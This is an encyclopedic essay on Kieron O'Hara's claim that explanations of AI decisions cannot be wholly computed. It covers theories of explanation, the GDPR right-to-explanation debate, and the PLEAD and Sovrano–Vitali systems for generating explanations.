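# Kieron O'Hara on explainable AI and the philosophy of explanation

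## Theories of explanation and O'Hara's early work on AI, 1948 to 2018

Kieron O'Hara is a philosopher, computer scientist and political writer and an emeritus fellow at the University of Southampton, according to ICANN's *Biography* of him. In *Explainable AI and the philosophy and practice of explanation* (2020), he argued that an account of an AI system's output that software generates by fixed rules, such as a list of the factors that counted most, cannot on its own explain a decision to the person it affects. He held that explaining is a social practice, a process rather than a text, so a computer can supply material for an explanation but cannot compute one.

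O'Hara's target is explainable AI, the methods meant to let people understand why an AI system produced a given output. The computer scientist Tim Miller (2017) observed that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, although philosophers and psychologists had written extensively on the question. O'Hara draws on the philosophical part of that literature, so his argument is hard to judge without knowing what the main theories claim.

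### Explanation as argument and as answer

Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce it. He developed this deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means, roughly, lawful) most famously in a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* dates the modern discussion from the model's development. The explaining statements must be true, the statement of the event must follow from them logically, and they must include at least one law of nature without which the deduction fails. For example, Newton's laws, together with the masses of Mars and the sun and their present positions and velocities, yield the position of Mars at a later date, and in that sense explain it. On Hempel's account, the deduction shows a person that the event was to be expected.

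Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to everyone who scores below 600. If an applicant scores 580, it follows that the software will refuse the loan. Hempel's model does not strictly cover this case, because a lending rule is not a law of nature. But a printout of the rule and the score has the same structure as his explanations, in which a conclusion follows from a general statement and particular facts.

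The best-known counterexample to the model concerns a flagpole. When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* = *h* / tan θ. Deriving *s* from *h*, θ and the fact that light travels in straight lines seems to explain the shadow. But the equation can be rearranged as *h* = *s* tan θ, and deriving the pole's height from its shadow also meets all of Hempel's conditions, though hardly anyone thinks the shadow explains the height. Wesley Salmon added a case of irrelevance: all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so John Jones fails to get pregnant. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the pills don't explain why he fails to get pregnant. Partly because of such cases, few philosophers now defend the model, as Cummins notes in *"How does it work?" vs. "What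 are the laws?"*.

Salmon's diagnosis was that the pole causes the shadow, and not the reverse. His first replacement theory, from 1971, treated an explanation as a collection of statistically relevant facts rather than an argument. A fact is statistically relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome within some population. Of the classical theories, this one is probably the closest to the ranked lists of factors that explainable AI often produces. It failed because statistical relevance does not determine what causes what. If B causes both A and C, the probabilities can show the same pattern of dependence as when A causes B and B causes C. Salmon later moved to a theory of physical causal processes, while Philip Kitcher proposed that explanations work by unifying many facts under few patterns of argument.

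Despite their disagreements, Hempel, Salmon and Kitcher all thought that explanation has a core that one can specify without mentioning who asks or who listens. They knew that a physicist and a layperson need different things from an explanation of why starlight bends near the sun, but they took this to be a fact about audiences, not about explanation. If they were right, it is hard to see why a program could not, at least in principle, compute the core.

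Bas van Fraassen denied that there is any such core. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has three parts, not all of them shown by its grammar: the fact in question, P; a contrast class, the set of alternatives that might have held instead of P; and a relevance relation, which fixes the sort of answer the questioner wants. A full answer has the form "P, in contrast to the alternatives, because A". His example is the question of why a certain electrical conductor is warped. The questioner may want to know why this conductor is warped when another one is straight, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. The answer wanted may be a cause or, if the shape has some use in a power station, a function. Only the context determines which. The refused applicant's question is open in the same way. "Why did the bank refuse me?"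 can mean why me rather than my neighbour, why this year rather than last year, or why a flat refusal rather than a smaller loan. Each version needs a different answer, though the software did exactly the same thing.

Van Fraassen argued the point with a story about a tower whose builder designed it to cast a shadow of a particular length. In that context, he suggested, the shadow does explain the height, so even in the flagpole case, people's interests determine which way the explanation runs. Critics answered that the builder's *desire* for the shadow explains the tower, and that the shadow itself still explains nothing. Kitcher and Salmon also objected that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation. If someone defines a relation of "astral influence", the position of the planets explains the hour of a person's death. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules such relations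 out, but then his theory of questions does little to separate explanations from non-explanations and relies on current science for much of that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a distinction that matters a great deal for O'Hara. People's interests can decide *which question* they ask without threatening any theory of explanation. The traditional theories would fail if interests also decided whether a given fact answers a fully stated question. Van Fraassen seems to have meant this stronger claim, but the examples securely support only the weaker one. The weaker claim doesn't rule out computing explanations, because a program could ask the applicant which contrast she has in mind and then work out the answer. O'Hara needed a further argument to conclude that explanation cannot be computed, and he drew it from the philosophy of language.

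### Explaining as something a speaker does

In lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people do more in speaking than state facts. Someone who calls "the ice is thin" to a skater performs an illocutionary act, here a warning. If the skater takes fright and turns back, that is a perlocutionary effect, which the speaker brings about by giving the warning. The skater has to take the words as a warning for the act to succeed, but she does not have to heed it. Promising, ordering and apologising work in much the same way.

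Peter Achinstein applied this to explanation in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983). On his definition, a speaker explains something when she intends her words to make it understandable, believes they are a correct answer to the question, and intends her audience to understand it by knowing that they are a correct answer. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) summarizes the theory as distinguishing explaining from answering by its illocution, the intent to explain.

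On Achinstein's view, the words alone never determine whether someone is explaining. A clerk who says "Your income was too low" may be explaining a refusal, making an excuse for it, or scolding the applicant. Understanding is a perlocutionary effect, so a clerk who sincerely tries to make the refusal understandable but leaves the applicant baffled has still explained it by Achinstein's definition, though not well.

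Achinstein's definition implies fairly directly that a program without beliefs or intentions explains nothing, whatever it prints, but it leaves open whether any program has them. It also puts few restrictions on what a speaker may use. A bank officer who hands over the printout, believes it is correct and intends the applicant to understand the refusal from it seems to meet all of Achinstein's conditions. The theory therefore gives O'Hara a reason to say that the text is not the explanation, but much less reason to say that it must be accompanied by a great deal of human work.

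### Expert systems as explanations of experts

O'Hara asked whether programs can help to explain people long before he asked whether they can explain their decisions to people. He began his academic career in the School of Psychology at the University of Nottingham, according to the Bookswarm client page about his website, and his early publications concern knowledge-based systems. A knowledge-based system is a program that stores facts and rules about some field and draws conclusions from them, for instance to diagnose an infection; expert systems are the best-known kind. Developers who followed the "model-based" approach started from a conceptual model, which describes the concepts an expert works with and the steps she takes from problem to solution, independently of any program code. In a conceptual model of diagnosis, the doctor might turn a reading of 39.5 degrees into "fever", connect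 fever with a class of infections, and narrow the class by further tests.

In *AI models as a variety of psychological explanation*, O'Hara and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt (1993) argued that whether an AI model of a doctor's expertise is informative to a psychologist depends on what one thinks a mind is. An ordinary realist about the mind holds that the expert's head contains definite states and processes, which a psychological explanation must describe correctly. O'Hara and Shadbolt argued that the models fail by this standard, because their basic terms describe what the expert knows, and such terms cannot supply the right links between the expert's tasks and the AI methods that carry them out. They offered an anti-realist, interpretative view as an alternative. On a view of this type, roughly, to credit someone with knowledge is to make sense of what she does, not to report on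 an item stored inside her, and a model that makes good sense of an expert's work can have psychological value.

William Clancey shared O'Hara and Shadbolt's doubts about the storehouse picture. In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989), he had argued that knowledge "is not a substance that can be stored", and that people who build expert systems are constructing models, often for the first time, instead of copying what is already in an expert's mind. O'Hara and Shadbolt's conclusion has a drawback, however, because a reader who remains a realist can accept every step of their paper and conclude that expert systems explain nothing about experts.

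O'Hara's Oxford doctoral thesis reached a similar conclusion through the philosophy of science. In *Mind as Machine*, O'Hara (1994) examined a group of major philosophies of explanation and found them "too restrictive and prescriptive" to be much use for evaluating many areas of science. This finding is plausible because Hempel's model requires laws, and biology, psychology and economics have few generalisations that pass the usual tests for being laws. Even Mendel's law of segregation has exceptions. In *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, a paper on what philosophy can offer explainable AI, McDonnell reports that philosophers still do not agree on the necessary and sufficient conditions for explanation. Instead of a single theory, O'Hara proposed a series of what he called sympathetic yardsticks, looser standards for judging a field's explanatory practices.

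In the rest of the thesis, O'Hara defined a type of model, the psychological competence model, and defended its use in explaining minds. In psychology, competence usually means what a person is able to do, as distinct from how the mind does it moment by moment. He then argued that the conceptual models behind knowledge-based systems are competence models, so they explain the expertise they model. Because systems built from conceptual models share much of the models' structure, he concluded that a limited class of the running programs explains expertise too. He called this an "existence proof" that computational processes can explain mental processes.

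O'Hara claimed only an existence proof, which needs just one good case. The weak point is probably his choice of standards. When standards are chosen in sympathy with a field's practice, it is not very surprising that the practice meets them, and a critic who prefers stricter standards will want to know which bad explanations these would have ruled out. The step from the conceptual model to the program also works only where developers carried the structure of the expert's reasoning over into the software. A system that learns its own statistical patterns from past loans has no conceptual model of a loan officer behind it, so the thesis gives no grounds for thinking that its workings explain anyone's reasoning. O'Hara continued this work for some years, with a further chapter, Shadbolt and O'Hara (1997), in *Model-based expert systems and the explanation of expertise*.

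O'Hara's 1994 thesis holds that computational processes can be explanatory, and his 2020 article holds that explanation cannot be computed. He could hold both positions because they concern quite different cases. In the thesis, psychologists use a program to explain human skill to other scientists. In the 2020 article, the computed account would itself have to explain a single decision to somebody who has just lost a loan or a benefit because of it. O'Hara allowed in 2020 that computed accounts are "likely to be important inputs to the explanatory process", and the expert system was more or less such an input in 1994. In the strict vocabulary of 2020, though, he would have to describe a conceptual model as something scientists use in explaining and not as an explanation.

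O'Hara's claim that explanation is an act and never a text is in tension with his early method. As a young man he objected to philosophers who laid down what explanation must be and so ruled out what working scientists do. His own claim is also a general ruling, and scientists do call equations, diagrams and published papers explanations. He could reply that by 2020 he was describing explanation as a social practice, which continues the thesis's preference for looking at what people do. But under the yardsticks of 1994, each field would have to show whether that practice really excludes texts.

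### The law as it stood in 2018

O'Hara placed his 2020 argument in the context of Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. That provision does not contain the word "explanation".

Article 22(1) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. An organisation may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) obliges the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to protect the person's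 rights and interests. These include at least "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller" and the rights "to express his or her point of view" and "to contest the decision".

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person may ask whether automated decision-making is taking place and, at least for the decisions that Article 22 covers, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for her. Much of this predated the GDPR, since the 1995 Data Protection Directive had already given people a right to know the logic of automatic processing, as Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale recall in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018).

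The disputed word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble. The recital lists nearly the same safeguards as Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) takes "after such assessment" to mean that the explanation comes after a human being has reviewed the decision. If that is correct, the recital describes something closer to O'Hara's picture of explanation than to a printout from the system.

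Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman asserted in 2016 that the GDPR creates a right to explanation, without arguing the point at length. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the regulation contains only a limited "right to be informed". The legislators had put the explanation in the recital and left it out of the article. On this reading, Article 15 requires general information about how a system works, not reasons for a particular decision. They also saw a loophole in the word "solely", because a trivial amount of human involvement might take a decision outside Article 22.

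Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought both sides had neglected the most important words in the text. They argued that because Articles 13 to 15 concern the rights of the person whose data it is, the information has to be meaningful to her, and she presumably has no technical training. As a practical test, they proposed that the information must at least let her use her other rights, for example by showing her enough about a decision to tell whether she has a claim for discrimination. "This is a right to explanation, whether one uses the phrase or not," they wrote. Theirs looks like the better reading of "meaningful", since the word would add very little if a general description that the person cannot use were enough to satisfy it. But their reading does not answer the objection that the legislators could have put the recital's words into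 Article 22(3) and chose not to.

The data protection authorities took a position in between. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) closed much of the loophole by requiring that a human reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and do more than make a token gesture. The guidelines required little explanation of the logic involved. Controllers should find "simple ways to tell the data subject about the rationale behind" a decision or the criteria for it, and need not disclose the full algorithm. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell noted in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that the guidelines did not include the right to explanation even among their suggestions for good practice.

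The same paper proposed a way to avoid the dispute. Controllers could give people a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, a person might be told that they would have got the loan if their income had been £3,000 higher. Such a statement reveals nothing about the inside of the system. It was meant to help a person understand the decision, find grounds to contest it and see what to change next time. Software can generate these statements, so the proposal also directly challenges anyone who thinks explanations cannot be computed, at least if a sentence that lets people act counts as an explanation.

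No court had settled the matter by the end of 2018, and some of the participants doubted that settling it would help much. Edwards and Veale pointed out that software can correctly identify the factors behind a decision and still leave the person affected with nothing she can use to contest it, correct it or object. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a gap that "survives any statute".

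## The 2020 argument that explanations cannot be wholly computed

On 7 July 2020 O'Hara spoke at "Explanations for AI: Computable or Not?", an online workshop at that year's ACM Web Science Conference. The organisers, from Southampton and King's College London, wanted arguments for and against computing explanations of decisions with major effects on individuals. Their call for papers, *Explanations for AI* (WebSci'20, 2020), defined a computable explanation as one that an algorithm generates by processing a set of rules. To produce these rules, people work out from the law and from governance requirements what an explanation has to contain, then turn those criteria into rules for the algorithm.

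For example, a bank's lawyer might conclude from the GDPR that refused applicants must learn which facts counted against them. An engineer then writes a rule that makes the software list, after every refusal, each factor that lowered the score, largest first. The software can then run without the lawyer or the engineer, even for a million applicants.

On this definition, software can certainly generate an output, because anyone can write such rules and run them, but it is an open question whether that output explains the decision. In the call, the organisers also asked how far the process "can and should be automated" and whether it needs "meaningful human involvement". Several of them had a practical interest in the answer because they were working on computed explanations in a project called PLEAD.

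O'Hara stated his claim in the title of a 2020 position paper: software never can, and never should, produce "wholly computable" explanations of what an AI system puts out in "sensitive contexts". He repeated the claim in an article that *Computer Law & Security Review* published online that October.

### The steps of the argument

In the article's abstract, O'Hara gives his main premises and his conclusion. The reasoning that joins them is partly a matter of reconstruction.

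O'Hara starts from the law. Explanations matter legally because the right to contest a decision under Article 22(3) of the GDPR is of little use to someone who cannot tell what went wrong. But he says he is asking what explanation consists in as a social practice, not "what counts as explanatory in legal terms". The law therefore cannot support his claim that no explanation can be wholly computed, since changing Article 22 would not change what explaining is.

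The next premise is that explanation is an illocutionary act. Suppose the bank's software writes "debt: −0.14" to a log file every night. Nobody has explained anything yet. If a loan officer later reads that line to an applicant who has asked why the bank refused her, he probably is explaining. This distinction doesn't require Achinstein's conditions about belief and intention, and the abstract doesn't commit O'Hara to them.

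The premise by itself gives O'Hara's conclusion little support, because organisations routinely perform illocutionary acts through software. An airline's booking system, for example, can commit the airline to carrying a passenger by sending a confirmation that no employee knows about. If a bank can refuse a loan by automatic message, it is not obvious why it cannot explain the refusal in the same way. O'Hara could answer that the bank does the explaining and the software only supplies the words. But his conclusion would then be nearly empty, because the bank could automate everything and still count as explaining.

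Much of his argument therefore depends on the further premise that explanation is "a process, not a text". Other writers on explainable AI have made similar claims. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes human explanations as iterative, in that the people involved may need several rounds to clear up confusion. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) describe explainability as an interactive process that produces understanding in a particular group of explainees, and distinguish it from transparency. They illustrate the difference with decision trees of different sizes. A very large tree is fully transparent, but a reader may still fail to understand it.

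Neither work concludes that computers cannot explain. *Explaining Explanations in AI* expects the process to involve "a mix of human and automated actors". Computation is also a process, and an interactive program can answer follow-up questions, so O'Hara needs some reason why such a process is not enough for an explanation.

According to Thorburn's report on the workshop, *#WebSci20* (2020), O'Hara's position rested in part on the view that computation is derivation that concerns only elements within the system under study. Neither of O'Hara's abstracts includes this point, but his conclusion seems to need it, and its role can be reconstructed with an example. Let *x* be everything the bank's system holds about an applicant, and let *g*(*x*) be the computed account. Two applicants have identical records, but one really owes the money, while the other repaid it months ago to a lender who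 never reported the payment. Both receive the same account, because fixed rules give the same output for the same input. If the two need different explanations, *g*(*x*) fails at least one of them. Improving *g* will not help, because the difference between them is not in *x*.

The reasoning is valid, but the bank can respond by enlarging *x*. The program could ask each applicant whether her debts are recorded correctly and add the answer to the record. A loan officer, too, can work only with what he has read or heard. To distinguish the officer from the program, O'Hara has to say that the officer can go beyond any list of questions drawn up in advance. The officer might ring the other lender, or notice that the applicant has misunderstood the word "default". Software that fits the workshop's definition probably can't do this unless its designers foresaw the need. The premise is much weaker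 when applied to software that converses freely and looks things up for itself, because it is unclear where "the system" ends.

If all the premises hold, the computed account is only an input, and people still have to do the explaining.

It also seems to follow that an explanation has to fit its audience and its circumstances, though O'Hara does not state this in either abstract. Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that he treats explanations as relative to their audiences and tailored so that the recipients understand them. The point about circumstances is an inference. If explaining is something one person does for another in a particular situation, it should matter, for instance, whether the applicant is preparing an appeal or looking for a different lender.

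### "Can" and "should"

The title of the position paper contains two claims that need different support. The "can" claim is about what explaining is, so if it is true, it holds whatever the law requires. The "should" claim depends on law and morality because it is about what organisations owe to people.

Even if it were proved that software cannot explain, a bank could still send out a computed account and call it an explanation. Anyone who accepts the "should" claim will object to that practice. Without such cases, the claim would add little to the proof, since there is no need to forbid the impossible.

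The restriction to "sensitive contexts" is odd if the "can" claim is meant to follow from the nature of explanation, because software would then be just as unable to explain why a streaming service recommended a western. The restriction makes more sense for the "should" claim, because a decision about a loan or a benefit may matter far more to the person affected than a film recommendation does.

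O'Hara uses "should" in the title of the position paper, but in both abstracts he argues only that computed accounts *cannot* serve as explanations on their own, so the case for "should" is another reconstruction. Article 22(3) entitles people to human intervention. If an organisation replaced all human contact with a printout, a person who disagreed would have nobody to persuade, however well the printout explained the decision. Mike (2026) reaches a compatible view from the law alone, treating explainable AI as necessary for contesting decisions under Article 22(3) but insufficient without genuine human oversight and rights to challenge. A reader can accept the reconstructed argument while rejecting O'Hara's philosophy of explanation, but the argument would lose its legal basis if the EU repealed Article 22.

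### A refused loan

Take an invented loan model that gives every applicant a starting score of 0.60 and then subtracts penalties. One applicant loses 0.14 for her debt and 0.05 for having lived only a short time at her address:

0.60 − 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.41

The threshold is 0.50, so the bank refuses her. Software can print these figures and compute a counterfactual explanation. With a debt penalty of 0.04 instead of 0.14, her score would have been 0.60 − 0.04 − 0.05 = 0.51, and she would have got the loan. Software can also report that without the address penalty she would still have been refused, with a score of 0.46.

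The applicant does not know how many pounds of debt correspond to a penalty of 0.04, or whether the bank has counted a car loan she paid off in March. She moved because her landlord sold the house, and she wants to know whether that matters and whom she should tell.

The loan officer who takes her call needs to know instead whether the debt record is up to date and whether he has the authority to approve someone who scored 0.41. An auditor would care less about this one applicant than about why the bank set the threshold at 0.50, whether the address penalty falls mainly on young people or recent immigrants, and how well the scores have predicted who repays.

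In *The dual function of explanations*, Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues similarly examine a refusal letter that cites a credit score of 350. The applicant might still ask whether the credit report was the sole reason and whether a human was involved, and a regulator might ask whether any human review was meaningful. They also distinguish an "account" from a standalone explanation, which answers a question without further clarification. This distinction is close to O'Hara's, but it leaves open that a good enough text could be an explanation by itself, which O'Hara denies.

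Not all of the open questions support O'Hara's argument. Software could calculate the sum in pounds, search the bank's records to see whether the total includes the car loan, and compare past scores with past repayments for the auditor. A better program could print all these answers along with the score. It could not derive the reason for the applicant's move from records that do not contain it, but it could ask her. If she asks the bank to think again, she wants somebody with the authority to change the decision to consider her reasons, and a fact alone would not satisfy her. The example shows fairly clearly that the printed figures are not enough, but it does not show that every computed text would be inadequate.

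Jennifer Cobbe addressed the auditor's questions at the workshop. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe and Singh (2020) see automated decision-making as a process with human and technical parts, which begins before the decision and continues after it. They think explanations focus too narrowly on the model, and propose "reviewability" instead. Organisations would keep suitable records at every stage so that others could review the whole process. Cobbe and Singh take this idea from the way courts review the decisions of public bodies. In the loan example, the records would show who chose the threshold and on what evidence.

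Unlike O'Hara, Cobbe and Singh can accept that the printout explains the model's output and still object that accountability requires information about much more than that output. Reviewability gives auditors more records and does not depend on a conversation with the applicant. O'Hara would presumably count those records as further inputs.

The records can also mislead. Thorburn reports that the participants discussed using provenance, the record of where data came from and what happened to it, and noted that inconsistent naming could undermine it. If one department of the bank counts mortgages as "debt" and another doesn't, the line "debt: −0.14" may be arithmetically correct but still misleading. The participants also thought that explaining decisions in real time was not truly feasible in 2020, but that this hardly mattered because people generally ask for explanations afterwards. The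 delay fits O'Hara's account because it gives an officer time to look at the file.

In *Exclusivity and paternalism in the public governance of explainable AI* (2021), Perry Keller and Archie Drake argue that the process of setting standards for explainable AI is "remarkably closed to effective public contestation". They want rules and standards that are open to challenge, as well as systems that are technically explainable. Their concern applies to the workshop's definition, because somebody must decide what an explanation has to contain before an algorithm can generate it. The bank's lawyer decided that applicants need to know which factors lowered their scores but not who chose the threshold, and no applicant had a say. A conversation with an officer would let an applicant ask about the threshold, but it would not give her any influence over the rule.

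### Letters and textbooks

The weakest step in O'Hara's argument is probably the one from "process" to "not a text", because people often explain things in writing. A biology textbook explains photosynthesis to students its author will never meet, and a bank's letter can explain a refusal to someone who never writes back. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) defines explaining something as communicating information that enables "some presumed audience" to reach a justified understanding of it. This definition allows for written explanations, because a writer can presume an audience without ever hearing from it.

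*On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines an explanation as a representation of the reason for a decision, which the explainee should be able to understand and accept. The paper acknowledges that "explanation" can also mean a dialogue, but adds that the dialogue results in an artifact that people can store and reuse. If a stored explanation still explains something to its next reader, it seems not to matter whether a person or a program produced it.

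O'Hara could best reply by dropping the claim that explanation requires a conversation while keeping the claim that it is an act. Writing a textbook is something an author does for her readers. She guesses what they already know, answers the questions they are likely to have, and rewrites the passages that confused them in the next edition. People say that the book explains photosynthesis much as they say that a knife cuts bread, but in both cases a person is using the object to do it.

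This reply creates a problem, because the engineer who wrote the bank's rule also imagined readers and guessed at their questions. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) treats the illocutionary side of explaining as anticipating questions that the explainee has not asked, and so as something designers can build into software. If anticipation is enough, the computed account is an explanation after all, which the engineer gave in advance and the software delivered later.

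O'Hara could still argue that the textbook author knew what she was explaining when she wrote, because photosynthesis is the same for every reader. The engineer wrote his rule before the applicant applied, so he never saw her file, and nobody at the bank has judged that "debt: −0.14" answers her question. An officer who reads the file and then writes to her has made that judgment, even if she never replies. On this version of the view, a text can explain a decision about one person only if somebody has checked it against her case. This fits the word "wholly" in O'Hara's title, and it also requires rather little of the bank, since an officer who looks at the printout for a minute and signs it has arguably done enough.

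The harder case is an applicant who receives the raw printout, which nobody has checked, and fully understands why the bank refused her. O'Hara can reply that people often understand things that nobody has explained to them. An engineer who inspects a cracked girder may see why a bridge fell, but the girder has not explained it to her. The reply is consistent, but it may not matter to the applicant. If the printout lets her correct the record and get the loan, she has lost nothing by not getting an explanation in O'Hara's sense. If the figures are correct but she thinks the refusal is unfair, she will still want somebody at the bank to hear her out, but she would want that even if software could explain.

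## Attempts to compute explanations after O'Hara, 2020 to 2026

In his 2020 abstract, O'Hara distinguished his question from the question of "what an AI system might compute using provenance metadata". Several organisers of the 2020 workshop were working on the latter question in PLEAD (Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions), where they built software that generates explanations from an organisation's records of how it reached a decision. In Bologna, Francesco Sovrano and Fabio Vitali tried to turn Achinstein's theory of explaining into a program.

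These projects are relevant to O'Hara's claim, but they are not replies to it. Hashemi and colleagues cite him, but PLEAD's papers on the legal role of explanations and on how to classify them do not, nor does Sovrano and Vitali's first paper.

### PLEAD: sentences from records

*A taxonomy of explanations to support Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a statement of details or reasons that helps its recipient understand a decision and, where necessary, act on it. O'Hara denies that a statement can be an explanation, so the definition does not answer his argument. A better way to test his argument is to look at what the software does and what it leaves to people.

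*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) describes how PLEAD's software generates explanations. A bank's systems log each step in processing an application. PLEAD's software turns the logs into a graph that links every piece of data to its origin, the activity that used it and the person or organisation responsible. When an explanation is due, a separate program, the Explanation Assistant, searches the graph for a pattern, such as a refusal together with the credit records that led to it. It puts the matching details into a sentence plan, and a language-generation library turns the plan into English.

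The team chose this older technique over generative AI because legally required explanations must be precise and not mislead, while generative models sometimes produce false statements. Developing a sentence took as little as two hours, and a bank can reuse it for every applicant it refuses.

Before an engineer writes any sentence plan, a "legal engineer" uses the taxonomy's nine dimensions to work out what the sentence is for. The dimensions are illustrated here with a loan refusal.

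| Dimension | What it settles | A loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the need to explain comes from | Data protection law and the regulator's guidance |
| Timing | Before or after the event | After the refusal |
| Autonomy | Whether the recipient has to ask | The bank sends it unasked |
| Trigger | The event that sets it off | The refusal |
| Content | The minimum information, and how personal or confidential it is | The late payments on file, but not the model's weights |
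| Scope | One case or all cases | This application |
| Explainability goal | What the recipient should understand or be able to do | Know the reasons and contest them |
| Intended recipient | Who will read it | The applicant |
| Criticality | Mandatory or recommended | Mandatory |

The content of the sample explanations depends heavily on who receives them. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Tsakalakis and colleagues include a refusal for an invented applicant, Alex, which gives "negative credit history" as the reason and lists three late payments. The version for the bank's staff adds that the score was 715, that the threshold was 750, and that 715 could have justified a loan of up to £10,000. An applicant might well ask the contrastive question of why the bank refused outright rather than offering a smaller loan. The records contain an answer, but only the staff receive it. The industry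 partners approved the samples, and one participant in the pilots compared full disclosure to asking Coca-Cola to print its formula on the bottle. The bank is limiting what it discloses, not what software can compute, and a loan officer under the same instructions would also have to withhold the answer.

Another sample is a letter explaining to two parents why their son did not get a place at their first-choice school. He ranked 33rd among the children who qualified by distance, and the school admitted only the first 18. This probably answers the question for most parents. But the letter also breaks down the admissions by criterion, and the figures add up to 185 children for 175 places. This is presumably a slip in an invented example, but a parent who noticed it would need to ask somebody to explain it.

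The team tested the texts in two focus groups, one at the credit reference agency Experian UK and one with the school admissions team at Southampton City Council. All the participants said the texts went further than their existing practice and would make decisions easier to understand. However, the participants were staff who produce such information or answer the public's questions, not refused applicants or disappointed parents. Their approval is good evidence that computed accounts help people whose job is to explain decisions, which O'Hara never disputed, but much weaker evidence that the texts can replace those people.

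In *The dual function of explanations*, Tsakalakis and colleagues from PLEAD argue that computed explanations can also serve as "detective controls", checks that reveal problems while a process is running. An applicant can use them to spot a mistake in her file, and the organisation can use them to check itself without an applicant's involvement. For example, the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. If the software generates a sentence linking a credit record to its source, its date and the bank's retention policy, a compliance officer can see whether the bank should already have deleted the record. Software can also confirm that an applicant saw the required privacy notice before she applied.

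This benefit remains even if O'Hara is right, because the officer has found the error whether or not the sentence counts as an explanation. But the method depends on what the organisation chose to log. It also works less well for fairness, because under the GDPR a bank should balance the effects of its processing against what people can reasonably expect, and a provenance record doesn't capture that balancing.

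The PLEAD researchers concede much to O'Hara on the main question. They think it unlikely that their system can "substitute a human explanation in every case", and they see its main contribution as helping people, such as a bank's employees, to explain better. They also say that translating the law into requirements remains manual work. However, they expect the system's texts to work also as "standalone explanations for individuals impacted by decisions".

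### Achinstein's theory as a specification

On Achinstein's definition, explaining requires a speaker who intends to be understood, and programmers have no obvious way to code such an intention. In *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) replaced the intention with something they could program. They observed that a professor who opens a course with an overview is explaining, although no student has asked anything yet. They concluded that explaining, unlike merely answering, includes answering questions nobody has asked. Their software therefore tries to answer a fixed list of "archetypal" questions about every concept: why, what for, how, who, where, when and what. They wrote that this removes "the need for a model of human intention".

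O'Hara could object to this definition. An encyclopedia answers why, how and when about thousands of subjects, so by this definition it seems to explain more than a loan officer who finds the one sentence an applicant needs. Sovrano and Vitali have described something that good explainers usually do, but it doesn't follow that anything that does it is explaining.

Sovrano and Vitali also take Achinstein to imply that filling in the blanks of a ready-made answer is not explaining, because it lacks the illocution. On this strict reading, PLEAD's sentence plans do not explain either. Sovrano and Vitali's own system instead selects passages from existing documents.

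For a test on credit decisions they gave it about 60 web pages, mostly from a consumer site on credit scores and from IBM. The software broke the text into roughly 57,000 triples, each consisting of two concepts and the words that connect them, and joined these into a knowledge graph, a network of linked concepts. To build an overview of a concept such as "credit inquiry", it takes each relevant snippet *a* and each archetypal question *Q*, represents both as lists of numbers (vectors) with a language model, and computes the inner product:

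pertinence(*a*, *Q*) = **v**(*a*) · **v**(*Q*)

If the result exceeds a threshold, the snippet counts as an answer. A snippet that answers several questions goes to the most specific one, so "why" takes precedence over "what". The software then summarises the answers and turns their important words into links to further overviews.

For their user study, Sovrano and Vitali recruited 103 people online and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups saw a copy of an IBM demonstration in which a neural network refuses a customer a loan and a second algorithm lists the factors that fell outside the acceptable range. One group had a static page and could search the web, while the other had the same page with clickable overviews. Each participant answered seven questions, which an evaluator marked right or wrong, and filled in a satisfaction questionnaire. Sovrano and Vitali analysed the results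 of 97 participants, 48 with the static page and 49 with the interactive one.

The interactive group gave more correct answers (Mann-Whitney *U* = 931, one-sided *p* = 0.036). The size of the effect follows from the same figures:

1 − 931 / (48 × 49) ≈ 0.60

In other words, a randomly chosen user of the interactive page would beat a randomly chosen user of the static one about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. No difference would be 50%. A two-sided test, which also allows for the overviews having made things worse, would give a *p* of about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The interactive group seemed less satisfied and took about two minutes longer at the median, but neither difference was statistically significant. They did find their version significantly more cumbersome.

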